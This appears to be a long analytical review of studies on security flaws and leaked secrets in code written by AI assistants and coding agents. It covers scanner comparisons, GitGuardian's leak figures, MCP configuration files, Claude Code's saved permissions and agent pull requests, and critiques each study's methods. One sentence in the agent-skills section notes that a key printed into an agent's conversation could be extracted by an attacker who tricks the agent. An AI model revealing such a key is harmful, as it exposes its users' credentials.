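Hamer et al. and Cotroneo et al. both tested gpt-3.5-turbo on Java. Hamer et al. found fewer flaws in its code than in Stack Overflow snippets, whereas Cotroneo et al. flagged 2.7 times as many of its functions as human functions from GitHub. The studies used different tasks, scanners and human code. A Stack Overflow snippet is usually a quick answer that nobody has to maintain. The GitHub functions came from a collection that favours popular projects, where other people may have reviewed and corrected the code over several years.

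The GitHub comparison therefore sets finished human code against a model's first draft, which makes the models look worse than they would against a programmer's first draft. Nobody has measured how much worse, but one way would be to scan the earliest saved version of each human function, which many projects still have in their history.

The age of the Stack Overflow answers, by contrast, makes ChatGPT look better than it would against answers written in 2023. Some date from 2008, so their writers could not have known about later attacks or recommendations, while ChatGPT was trained on more recent material.

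The human programmers also had the rest of the project. If it already had a settings file, their code could read a password from it, while a model given only a description had to make something up. In the original Copilot study, hardcoded credentials were rare when the unfinished program already read its password from the settings. Without that context, the models probably did worse than an assistant that can read the whole project would, particularly on hardcoded credentials.

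It may also distort the scanner's results. Suppose a programmer's function runs a system command by calling another function in the project. Semgrep would not flag the first function, even if the second were unsafe. A model that isn't given the second function has to write the code that runs the command itself, and Semgrep may flag that code. This could explain part of the gap in command injection findings in Python, where ChatGPT's code had 13,419 and human code had 2,243.

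### Prompts, unusable code and scanners

The docstrings describe code that people had already written, so they can include those people's decisions. If a docstring specifies the MD5 hash of a password, both the human and the generated version will probably use weak cryptography. This makes people and models look more alike than they would if both had started from the same feature request. The models had probably also seen many of the original functions in training. Improta and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized the originals would write code closer to the human version, which would also make the gap look smaller.

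The models sometimes returned nothing, or code that the scanner could not read. These failures generally counted as free of flaws, which makes the models look better. They made up 15.5% of DeepSeek's Java functions and 16% of Qwen's C functions. If Semgrep flagged none of them, leaving them out would raise DeepSeek's flagged share in Java from 19.6% to about 23%, and Qwen's in C from 6.7% to 8.0%. Qwen's share would still be below the human share, which would be 9.3%.

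Semgrep's mistakes are harder to account for. Improta and colleagues argue that false positives affect people and models equally, so they cancel out in a comparison. That is only true if people and models write code in a similar style, and the same paper shows that they do not. Two problems, sensitive information in logs and leftover debugging code, made up 62% of DeepSeek's Java findings. Some of these may be harmless print statements in what the model treated as a standalone example, which would make DeepSeek look worse than it is. Even without these two types, DeepSeek would have almost five times as many findings as people.

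Semgrep could also be biased in the models' favour. Many of its rules were written to catch human mistakes, so it may miss flaws more typical of models. Neither paper estimates how many flaws it missed.

### A newer model

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the results probably overstate how often current assistants write insecure code. Improta and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this. They ran gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 of the Python tasks and 1,000 of the Java tasks, and in both languages it wrote fewer vulnerable functions than ChatGPT had.

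They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 especially difficult tasks. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human-written ones.

| Functions with a security finding | People | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% |

The difference is statistically significant in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. Python is also the only language in which Claude had significantly more high-severity findings (7.5% of its functions, compared with 1.5% of the human ones). Length cannot explain the Python result, since Claude's functions were almost exactly as long as the human ones.

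The choice of tasks might explain some of the gap between Claude and people. The researchers picked tasks on which at least two of the older models had several problems of the same kind, but did not require the human version to have any. If Claude shares some of the older models' weaknesses, these tasks would exaggerate the gap. The Copilot experiment had the opposite problem, because it only used places where people had failed.

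However, the tasks seem difficult for people too. Semgrep flagged 15.5% of the human Python functions in this set, compared with 5.6% in the full collection. Claude's rate on ordinary functions is probably also much lower than 28%, but nobody has published a test of a current model on a random sample of the same collection. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since the human functions, prompts and scanner settings are all public.

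## Hardcoded secrets in commits written with AI tools

In two of the same-task comparisons, ChatGPT hardcoded credentials more often than people did, but it presumably invented most of them. An invented password is dangerous if it ends up in a running program, but it isn't a leak. To leak a working key, an assistant usually has to get it from the developer's prompt, a settings file or a similar source. A model can also repeat a key from its training data, which a later section covers. Scans of public code come closer to measuring real leaks because they search what developers have published.

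The most widely quoted scan is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in the 1.94 billion public commits made on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets. News reports focused on its finding that commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, but GitGuardian's monthly figures show that this gap had closed by December.

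### How GitGuardian counts secrets

GitGuardian found 55.4% of the secrets with specific detectors, which match the format of a particular service's keys, such as the letters AKIA at the start of an Amazon access key. It found the rest with generic detectors, which flag random-looking text in suspicious places, such as next to the word `password`. A machine-learning filter then removes harmless text that resembles a secret, including some dummy passwords from tests.

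GitGuardian improved this filter for the 2026 report and recounted earlier years, which lowered its total for 2024 from 23.8 million to about 21 million. The 2025 total is 34% above the revised figure but only 21% above the original one. Recounting is the right way to compare years, but the change shows how much the totals depend on the method. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the original figure as "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitHub reported 39 million secret leaks for 2024, almost twice GitGuardian's revised total.

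GitGuardian labels a commit AI-assisted if it came from an AI tool's own account or if its message lists an AI tool as a co-author. Its figures for Claude Code come from the co-author lines. These lines show that the tool took part in the commit, but the developer may still have typed the secret. Much AI use leaves no label, so the commits GitGuardian counts as human include some AI-written code.

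### What the 1.5% and 3.2% measure

GitGuardian reports that 1.5% of all public commits contained a credential, compared with 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code. The 1.5% appears to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.48%. One commit can contain several secrets, so the share of commits with a leak is probably lower.

The Claude Code figure also seems to be the number of secrets per commit rather than the share of commits that leak a secret. Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of all commits and 0.9% of leaks, or about 7.8 million commits and 258,000 secrets. That is 3.3 secrets per 100 commits, which matches the published 3.2%, allowing for rounding. A single settings file with five keys counts five times, so if Claude Code's leaks more often came in batches, its ratio could be double the baseline without twice as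 many commits leaking anything.

The same totals show that leaks grew more slowly than code did.

| | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New secrets | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Public commits | 1.94 billion | +43% |
| Active developers | 22.8 million | +33% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 14.8 | −6% |
| Secrets per developer | 1.26 | about +1% |

GitGuardian attributes the rise to the volume of code and notes that the number of secrets per repository has been stable for years. It attributes that stability partly to GitHub's push protection, which blocks many common types of key before they become public.

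These figures do not fully support the title of an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). All the secrets in labelled Claude Code commits would account for less than 4% of the increase. AI tools may well have driven much of the growth in commits, but GitGuardian did not measure that.

### The gap closed by December

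Developers made only 22 commits with Claude Code's co-author line in January 2025, so the early rates are unreliable. By August the rate had reached 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human baseline. It then fell steadily to 13 per 1,000 in December, level with the human rate, while the number of Claude Code commits grew to 2.16 million a month.

SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) mentions this convergence in the article but not in the headline, and the OECD summary leaves it out. The headline also applies a result for one tool to all AI coding assistants. GitGuardian did the same in its press release, which says that "AI-assisted code" in general leaks secrets at double the baseline rate.

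The annual and monthly figures are inconsistent. The annual rate of 32 per 1,000 is higher than the rate of 31 in August, the peak month, which is impossible if both use the same method. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 13, so even if all the others had leaked secrets at the August rate, the annual average would be only about 26 per 1,000. That is twice the human baseline of about 13 that the monthly figures imply, so on those figures "twice the rate" is an upper limit for the year.

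GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. The company excludes repositories with extreme leak rates, and it may have excluded more of them from the monthly figures than from the annual ones. This is a guess, but such a difference would also help explain why the human baseline was about 13 in both August and December even though the average for all commits over the year was almost 15.

### Longer commits

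From April 2025, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as human ones on average, so length could explain part of the gap in leaks. Dividing the leak ratio by the length ratio gives a rough estimate of the gap that length doesn't explain.

| Claude Code compared with baseline | Secrets per commit | Lines per commit | Secrets per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.4 times | about 2 times | about 1.2 times |
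| December 2025 | equal | 1 to 2 times | 0.5 to 1 times |
| Whole year, as published | 2.1 times | up to 2 times | 1.1 times or more |

Commit length could therefore explain most of the gap when it was widest. The December estimate is a range because GitGuardian contradicts itself. It says in one place that the lengths had evened out by the end of the year, and in another that Claude Code commits "remain consistently larger".

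These estimates assume that a commit with twice as many lines has twice as many secrets, which is doubtful. Secrets tend to appear in settings files and in code that connects to other services, so a thousand extra lines of page layout would add very few. A few very large commits can also raise the average length without changing the length of a typical commit. A better analysis would compare commits of similar length that change similar files, which GitGuardian could do with its existing data.

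The same problem affects an earlier finding about Copilot. GitGuardian's *Yes GitHub Copilot Can Leak Secrets* reports that in a sample of about 20,000 repositories where Copilot was active, 6.4% had leaked at least one secret, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. The company says this may be because model-written code is less secure or because assistants push developers to put speed ahead of security.

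Repositories with Copilot may simply have been busier. If every commit had the same small chance of leaking a secret, repositories with 40% more commits would be about 40% more likely to contain one, which matches the gap. GitGuardian also does not say whether the secrets appeared before or after the developers started using Copilot. In the same post, it cites a study of 435 Copilot-generated snippets from GitHub projects, of which five (1.15%) had hardcoded credentials. GitGuardian gives no human baseline for that study, so the figure cannot show whether Copilot makes leaks more likely.

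### Why the rate might have risen and fallen

GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and suggests that the model or the workflow around it had improved. That is plausible, but the decline seems to have started before the release. If Claude Code commits also shrank from twice the length of human commits to the same length, that alone could have lowered the rate from 31 to about 15 per 1,000. Better models would then need to account for only the remaining drop to 13.

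The people using Claude Code also changed as it grew. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners may be more likely to publish a key by accident. If they were also more likely to use Claude Code, the leak rate in its commits would rise regardless of the model's behavior. The published figures can't be used to check this because GitGuardian does not break down its results by experience. Comparing the same developers before and after they adopted the tool would help.

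People who code with AI may also have been working on different projects. They probably build more apps that call a language model, which requires a key. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Push protection is also less likely to recognise keys from new companies. But AI services accounted for only about 4% of all secrets and 8% of the overall increase. Some of the 81% rise may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during the year.

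GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and publish, and can ignore warnings or tell the assistant to include a key. That makes developers responsible for the leaks, but it doesn't establish what causes them. An assistant that puts keys where busy developers overlook them will increase leaks, even if every developer could have caught the mistake. GitGuardian only detects secrets that have been published, so its data can't show whether the gap arises because assistants hardcode more keys or because developers check less carefully.

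GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the problem. The report recommends the company's own scanner, and *AI Hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* (McDaniel, 2026) promotes a GitGuardian product that blocks secrets before these assistants can use them. The monthly decline weakens the case for buying these products, which is a reason to take the decline seriously.

No comparable series seems to exist for 2026. *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* reports that GitHub made its secret scanning available inside coding agents' workflows that month, so an agent can now find a key before committing it. This may have lowered leak rates, but GitGuardian's figures end too early to show whether it did.

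### Setup guides that tell users to paste in keys

Some secrets leak through the files that connect an assistant to other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to give AI models access to outside tools and data. A small program called an MCP server handles each connection, and a configuration file lists the servers an assistant can use. This made-up example gives an assistant access to a shop's database.

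```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "shop-database": {
      "command": "postgres-mcp",
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI": "postgresql://admin:k7Qz2@db.example.com/shop"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The password, `k7Qz2`, is between the user name and the database address. Anyone who publishes this file with the rest of the project publishes the password too.

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. It partly blames setup guides, because popular ones show users how to put keys directly into the file, so a developer can leak a key by following the instructions.

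Independent research supports this explanation. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which gives a program limited access after the user logs in, so nobody has to paste a key into a file. OAuth is more common among servers that run online. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 of these and found OAuth on 30% and fixed keys or tokens on 29%.

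Templates, like guides, can lead developers to leak secrets. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes mcp.so, a public directory of MCP servers that invited developers to submit an example configuration. The site's template was for a server that needs a GitHub token, and the researchers found a working token in one of the published examples.

Secrets in MCP files make up less than 0.1% of the total, so they matter more as an example of a new habit spreading than for their number. They also cannot explain much of Claude Code's higher leak rate. Even if all 24,008 had come from Claude Code commits, they would be less than a tenth of the roughly 258,000 secrets leaked in those commits.

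### Keys that Claude Code saves in its settings

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported a leak caused by the way Claude Code stores permissions. Claude Code asks before it runs a new command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, it saves the exact command in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder, as Lakera, another security company, also describes. The saved command might look like this:

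```
PGPASSWORD=k7Qz2 psql -h db.example.com
```

Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of a Claude Code settings file on GitHub, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). About 1% of them (1,122 files) contained a total of 1,379 secrets. Including older versions of projects, shared settings and saved conversations, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories (Smith, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, 2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives the number of files, 1,122, as the number of secrets. Apiiro did not try the credentials, so it does not know how many still worked.

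The risk grows as developers approve more commands. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, so a better model would not fix this fault in the tool's design. Anthropic's head of Claude Code has said the company is considering removing secrets from saved commands.

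Lakera looked for the same file in about 46,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It found the file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files contained live credentials, according to *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* from bdtechtalks. These numbers are small, but anyone who installs a package with live credentials also receives those credentials.

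### Agent skills

Agent skills are another new place where secrets leak. A skill is a package of written instructions and code that an AI agent uses to do a task, such as collecting data from a website. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from a large online marketplace and found credential leaks in 520 (3.1%). Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 apparently leaked credentials by accident.

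Most of the accidental leaks came from debugging code that prints a key to the screen. This may be harmless in an ordinary program, but an agent reads what a skill prints, so the key enters its conversation and an attacker may be able to trick the agent into revealing it. Another 107 skills had hardcoded credentials, and commit messages showed signs of AI assistance in about 72% of those cases.

The 72% needs a baseline before it can show that AI coding tools spread insecure patterns at scale, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it. People who write skills for AI agents probably use AI agents to write them. If 72% of the skills without hardcoded credentials also had these signs, the tools would have made no difference. The researchers could check by searching the commit messages of the other skills in their sample for the same signs.

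Researchers provide better evidence that leaks spread by copying. After they reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hardcoded credentials, but more than 50 independent copies of the repositories still contained the credentials.

Many owners leave leaked keys active for years. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If the working keys that leaked from Claude Code commits in August 2025 last as long, most of them will still be usable in early 2029, even though the leak rate returned to normal within months.

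## Pull requests by coding agents and by people in the same projects

GitGuardian compared commits written with Claude Code against almost all other commits on public GitHub. The two groups differed in their authors, projects and tasks as well as in their use of AI, and these other differences (confounders) could produce a result by themselves. Comparing pull requests (proposed changes to a project) removes some confounders, because many projects receive pull requests from both coding agents and people.

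Pull requests by agents and by people in the same project usually face the same coding rules, automatic checks and reviewers. If they also arrive in the same months, neither group benefits from a scanner that the project installed later. The tasks can still differ, since a maintainer might give an agent a small, well-described job and leave the login system to a person.

### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of agents' pull requests use data from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which describes 932,791 requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened before August 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 requests to 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

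The dataset also has 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. They run from January to June 2025, while the agents' requests run from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues checked the human sample in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) and removed 1,044 requests (16%) that bots or AI agents had created. Including these would have made any difference between the groups harder to see.

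### Fewer hardcoded credentials in agents' requests

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared all 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 human ones. The human requests came from 810 repositories that had also received agent requests, and the number from each was capped so that no project dominated.

Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns associated with eight flaw types. Limiting the search to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript left 7,708 agent pull requests and 1,225 human ones. Such patterns find security smells, not proven vulnerabilities, and can be very inaccurate. An early pattern for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated that count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

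For each result, the table gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the smell in an agent's pull request divided by the odds of finding it in a person's. A ratio below 1 means the smell was rarer in agents' requests.

| Requests containing | Agents | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight smells | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.63 (0.47–0.85) |
| Hardcoded credentials | 0.9% | 2.2% | 0.39 (0.25–0.62) |
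| Code that runs text as a program | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.25 (0.11–0.56) |

No flaw type was significantly more common in the agents' code. Weak cryptography and cross-site scripting appeared more often there, but in too few cases to tell whether the difference was real. The length of the requests doesn't explain the agents' lower rates, because their requests were typically a little longer than people's.

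The comparison is less closely matched than the 810 shared repositories suggest. Those repositories contain only 9,750 of the agent requests, but the agents' percentages seem to include requests from all 2,807 repositories. The odds ratios' intervals are about as narrow as the full 7,708 requests would produce. In a later analysis of merged requests, Codex alone contributes 17,756, more than all the agent requests in the shared repositories. Many of the agents' requests therefore come from projects with no human requests to compare them with. Kraishan has released the code, so repeating the analysis on the shared repositories alone should be easy.

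### Large differences between products

| | Requests scanned | Median lines changed | Any smell | Hardcoded credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 52 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Codex | 4,570 | 63 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Cursor | 571 | 96 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Code | 241 | 495 | 9.5% | 3.3% |

Codex wrote 59% of the agent requests that Kraishan scanned, so the average for agents largely reflects Codex. If Codex were excluded, the share of requests with hardcoded credentials would be about 1.5% for the other four agents combined. That is still below the 2.2% for people, but the difference could be due to chance.

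Claude Code's 3.3% is only about eight pull requests, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 6.4%, a range that includes the human rate. Chance is less likely to explain the 9.5% with any smell, which is about 23 requests. But Claude Code's typical request was more than nine times as long as a person's, so there were many more places for a smell to appear.

Kraishan also compared the number of smells per added line, and Claude Code still did slightly worse than people. This doesn't really correct for length, because over 90% of requests had no smells. The statistic ranks requests from lowest to highest, so it mostly depends on how many requests had any smells.

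Almost all the human pull requests whose files Kraishan retrieved had been merged, but only about 59% of Claude Code's had. If maintainers tend to reject code with obvious flaws, this difference would make Claude Code look worse than the human baseline.

Kraishan acknowledges that users choose which agent to use and for which tasks. A product may have few smells because it writes safer code or because its users give it easier work. The data end in July 2025, and the products have changed a lot since then, so these rankings are a poor guide to today's versions.

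### Reverts and bug fixes

For each merged request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and checked the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages indicating a revert, which undoes an earlier change. By this measure, maintainers reverted 6.1% of Codex's requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people.

These rates are probably too high. The method, as described, does not check whether the commit undid that particular pull request, so it could count reverts of unrelated changes to the same file, especially if the file is edited often.

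In their census of agent commits, Khosravani and Mockus found much lower revert rates, although a commit is usually a smaller change than a pull request. For each bug fix by a person, they also checked whether AI had written the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the share of fixes where it had by AI's share of all commits in the project. A result below 1 means AI commits came before bug fixes less often than chance would predict.

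| | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted, same projects | Bug-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The bug-fix ratios count only fixes that people made, which could explain most of the agents' apparent advantage. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found in *Who Finishes the Job?* that people wrote 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests but 27.4% of the fixes to agents' pull requests. Agents wrote most of the others. If agents' code needed as many fixes as human code, counting only human fixes would give a ratio of about 0.31, close to the results for Claude Code and OpenHands. This correction is rough because the two studies cover different agents and kinds of contribution.

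Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also counted fixes directly, by looking for later requests that corrected a merged one within 30 days. Human annotators and a language model then confirmed the links. Such fixes followed 3.7% of agents' requests (74 of 2,012) and 2.3% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the 218 repositories with both kinds of request, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Unlike Kraishan, the researchers compared requests within the same repositories and used the same end date for both groups.

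A follow-up fix does not always mean worse code. Someone using an agent might merge a change quickly and the next day correct a mistake that someone working without one might have caught before opening the pull request. Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes of the five agents in this study but the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's, so its ranking depends on the measure.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by coding agents with the same number by people in Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents were about as likely as people to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

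None of these measures is strong evidence about security. A program with a hardcoded key, for example, works normally, so its users have no bug to report.

### Studies that found more security problems

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, contradict Kraishan most directly. They examined commits made between May 2025 and May 2026 to 182 projects with sustained agent use. They ran Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit so that they counted only new findings. After adjustment for project and file type, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per line as human commits, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones.

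This is better evidence about security flaws in general than Kraishan's, because the data are newer, Semgrep has many more rules than Kraishan's eight text patterns, and the analysis accounts for both project and length. Both results could still be true, since agents might hardcode fewer credentials but make more of the other mistakes that Semgrep detects.

The precision of Xia and Miller's estimates is less certain, because findings often cluster. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) counted 853 new Semgrep findings across 675 security-related agent requests, 109 of them from a single request. A few such commits could shift an average. Rabbi and colleagues found at least one new problem in 15.4% of the requests, and 5.7% of the findings were hardcoded credentials. The study had no human comparison group.

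The difference may also depend on how much of the work people leave to the agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Commits with only human code introduced 0.12 Semgrep findings per 1,000 lines, and commits with both human and AI code introduced 0.15. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, the rate was 0.47.

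That last gap may be exaggerated. The average for all commits was 0.13, which is only possible if the almost entirely AI-written commits made up no more than about 6% of the lines, even though they came from 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must therefore have been far larger. If they included data files or copied libraries, those lines would lower the human rate without reflecting how carefully people write code. The study also compares different projects and developers, without the matching that makes Xia and Miller's results more convincing.

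### Who reviews the agents' work

Duma and colleagues report that 61% of agents' pull requests get no review, a figure that is often repeated. It covers all the projects in the AIDev subset, including many with no human pull requests for comparison. In projects that had both, agents' requests were more likely than people's to get a review.

| In the same projects | Agents' requests | Human requests |
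|---|---|---|
| Any review, including by AI | 71% | 65% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments about the change, per request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts. People reviewed about the same share of agents' pull requests as of other people's, but wrote fewer comments on the agents' code. A quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error. The table's comment figures exclude these instructions but include remarks like "thanks", so they overstate how much scrutiny the code received.

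Other studies found a larger gap. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones, although coverage was improving. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the human ones.

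Kraishan has review data only for agents' pull requests. Copilot's received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The length of Claude Code's requests may explain the wait.

Less review might let more flaws through. Xia and Miller found that in projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agents' code needed about 6% more later changes relative to human code. But projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or less experienced developers, and most of those changes were not security fixes. The number of reviews also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code. Experiments with developers can test that more directly.

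### Why the two findings on secrets disagree

GitGuardian found about twice as many secrets per commit in Claude Code's work as in public commits overall, but Kraishan found hardcoded credentials in less than half as many agent pull requests as human ones. Both findings could be right because the studies differ in many ways.

| | GitGuardian | Kraishan | Could this reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
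| Product | Claude Code | Five agents, mostly Codex | Yes |
| Projects | All of public GitHub | More than 100 stars | Yes |
| Review | Commits with or without review | Pull requests | Yes |
| Files | Code and settings files | Code in three languages | Yes |
| Unit | Secrets per commit | Requests with at least one smell | Yes |
| Detector | Known key formats and filtered guesses | Simple text patterns | Possibly |
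| Months | All of 2025 | December 2024 to July 2025 | Probably not alone |

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is that they covered different mixes of coding agents. Claude Code wrote only 3% of the agent pull requests that Kraishan scanned. Its rate of hardcoded credentials was 1.5 times the human rate, though this is based on about eight cases. Claude Code is the only tool that both studies measured, and their results for it point in the same direction.

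The mix of agents also differs greatly between pull requests and commits. AIDev has only 5,137 pull requests by Claude Code, while Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 of its commits. Codex had 814,522 pull requests, but only 843 commits carried a trace of it. The type of work differs too, even for the same agent. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified commits, which were more often bug fixes.

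The projects and their review practices could matter just as much. GitGuardian's scan includes beginners' experiments and covered 69.6 million repositories in 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. If many of those beginners use Claude Code, its leak rate could be high across GitHub even if it leaks fewer keys than people do in established projects. Reviewers in established projects may also catch a key and ask for its removal. Kraishan's search appears to use the final version of each pull request, so it would miss the deleted key, but GitGuardian would still find it in the earlier commit.

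Settings files are another possible cause. An agent might follow good practice by moving a password out of the code, but then publish the settings file that contains it. Kraishan's search would find nothing wrong with the code, while GitGuardian would count a leak.

Measuring leaks per line rather than per commit or pull request could reverse the comparison between agents and people, even if every scanner were perfect. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, found that the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit 21. In Kraishan's data, a typical Codex pull request was only about 1.2 times as long as a human one. If agents leaked 40% fewer secrets per line than people, they would still leak about 1.7 times as many per commit at the lengths in *Agent or Human?*, but about 30% fewer per pull request at the lengths in Kraishan's data.

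The detectors could bias the result in either direction. Kraishan's patterns may flag dummy passwords in tests, some of which GitGuardian filters out. If people wrote more of those tests than agents did, they would look worse in Kraishan's study. The months each study covers matter less. Kraishan's data end just before the gap in GitGuardian's data peaked in August 2025, which could make the gap smaller but would not by itself make agents look better than people.

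A direct test would be to run the same secret scanner over commits by Claude Code and by people in the same projects, and compare changes of similar length. Xia and Miller have already collected suitable commits from 182 projects.

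## Vulnerabilities traced back to AI-written code

Many findings in the pull-request studies are security smells that may never harm anyone. Published vulnerabilities are better evidence of harm, because each record describes a particular flaw in a particular product. To link one to an AI coding assistant, researchers have to work out who or what wrote the flawed code, and they have tried three methods.

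| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Look for a comment, account or co-author line that credits an AI tool | Misses unlabelled AI code |
| Detectors | Guess from the style of the code | Mistake human code for AI code |
| Tracing | Start from a published fix, find the commit that added the flaw and check it for a label | Misses unlabelled AI code and flaws without a public fix |

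### How reliable labels are

A tool's settings partly determine whether a commit has a label. Horikawa and colleagues point out that users of Claude Code can replace its credit line with any text, and users of Cursor can turn theirs off. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. heise online's *WTF* describes a version of the setting that names Copilot as co-author even if it only completed a line. A jump in labelled commits can therefore come from a new default, and a label can mean that the tool wrote one line or a whole file.

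AI labels can also be wrong. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched for them on commits cited in security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities. The search matched 498 advisories, but 29 were discarded because the co-author named Devin was a person, not the coding agent of that name.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could identify AI-written commits without labels. They removed all signs of authorship from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to recognise the work of five agents. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked the agent's as more likely to be AI-written about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so at most a third of the flagged commits had originally carried an agent's label.

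The true figure may be somewhat better, since some apparent false alarms could be unlabeled AI commits. The detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Given only the code, it ranked the pair correctly about 72% of the time.

### Files that credit an AI tool

In an early label-based study, Yujia Fu and colleagues ran static analysis on GitHub code that developers had attributed to Copilot. Schreiber and Tippe extended the approach to four tools. They started with 7,703 files, dropped 586 in which the tool's name was not in a comment, and found a flaw in 861 (12.1%) of the remaining 7,117.

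The share of files the scanner flagged depended more on the programming language than on the AI tool. Among files credited to ChatGPT or Copilot, it flagged 16% to 19% of those in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3% to 7% in TypeScript. In the Python files credited to Copilot, 57% of the findings were variables set but never used, which have little to do with security.

It is also unclear how much of the flawed code came from AI. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after a comment such as "written with ChatGPT" as AI-generated, but the first flaw typically appeared 43 lines below the comment. The comment might refer only to the function directly below it, and a person may have written the rest. They collected the files in February 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. Like Fu and colleagues, they did not compare this code with human-written code.

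### A detector for code without labels

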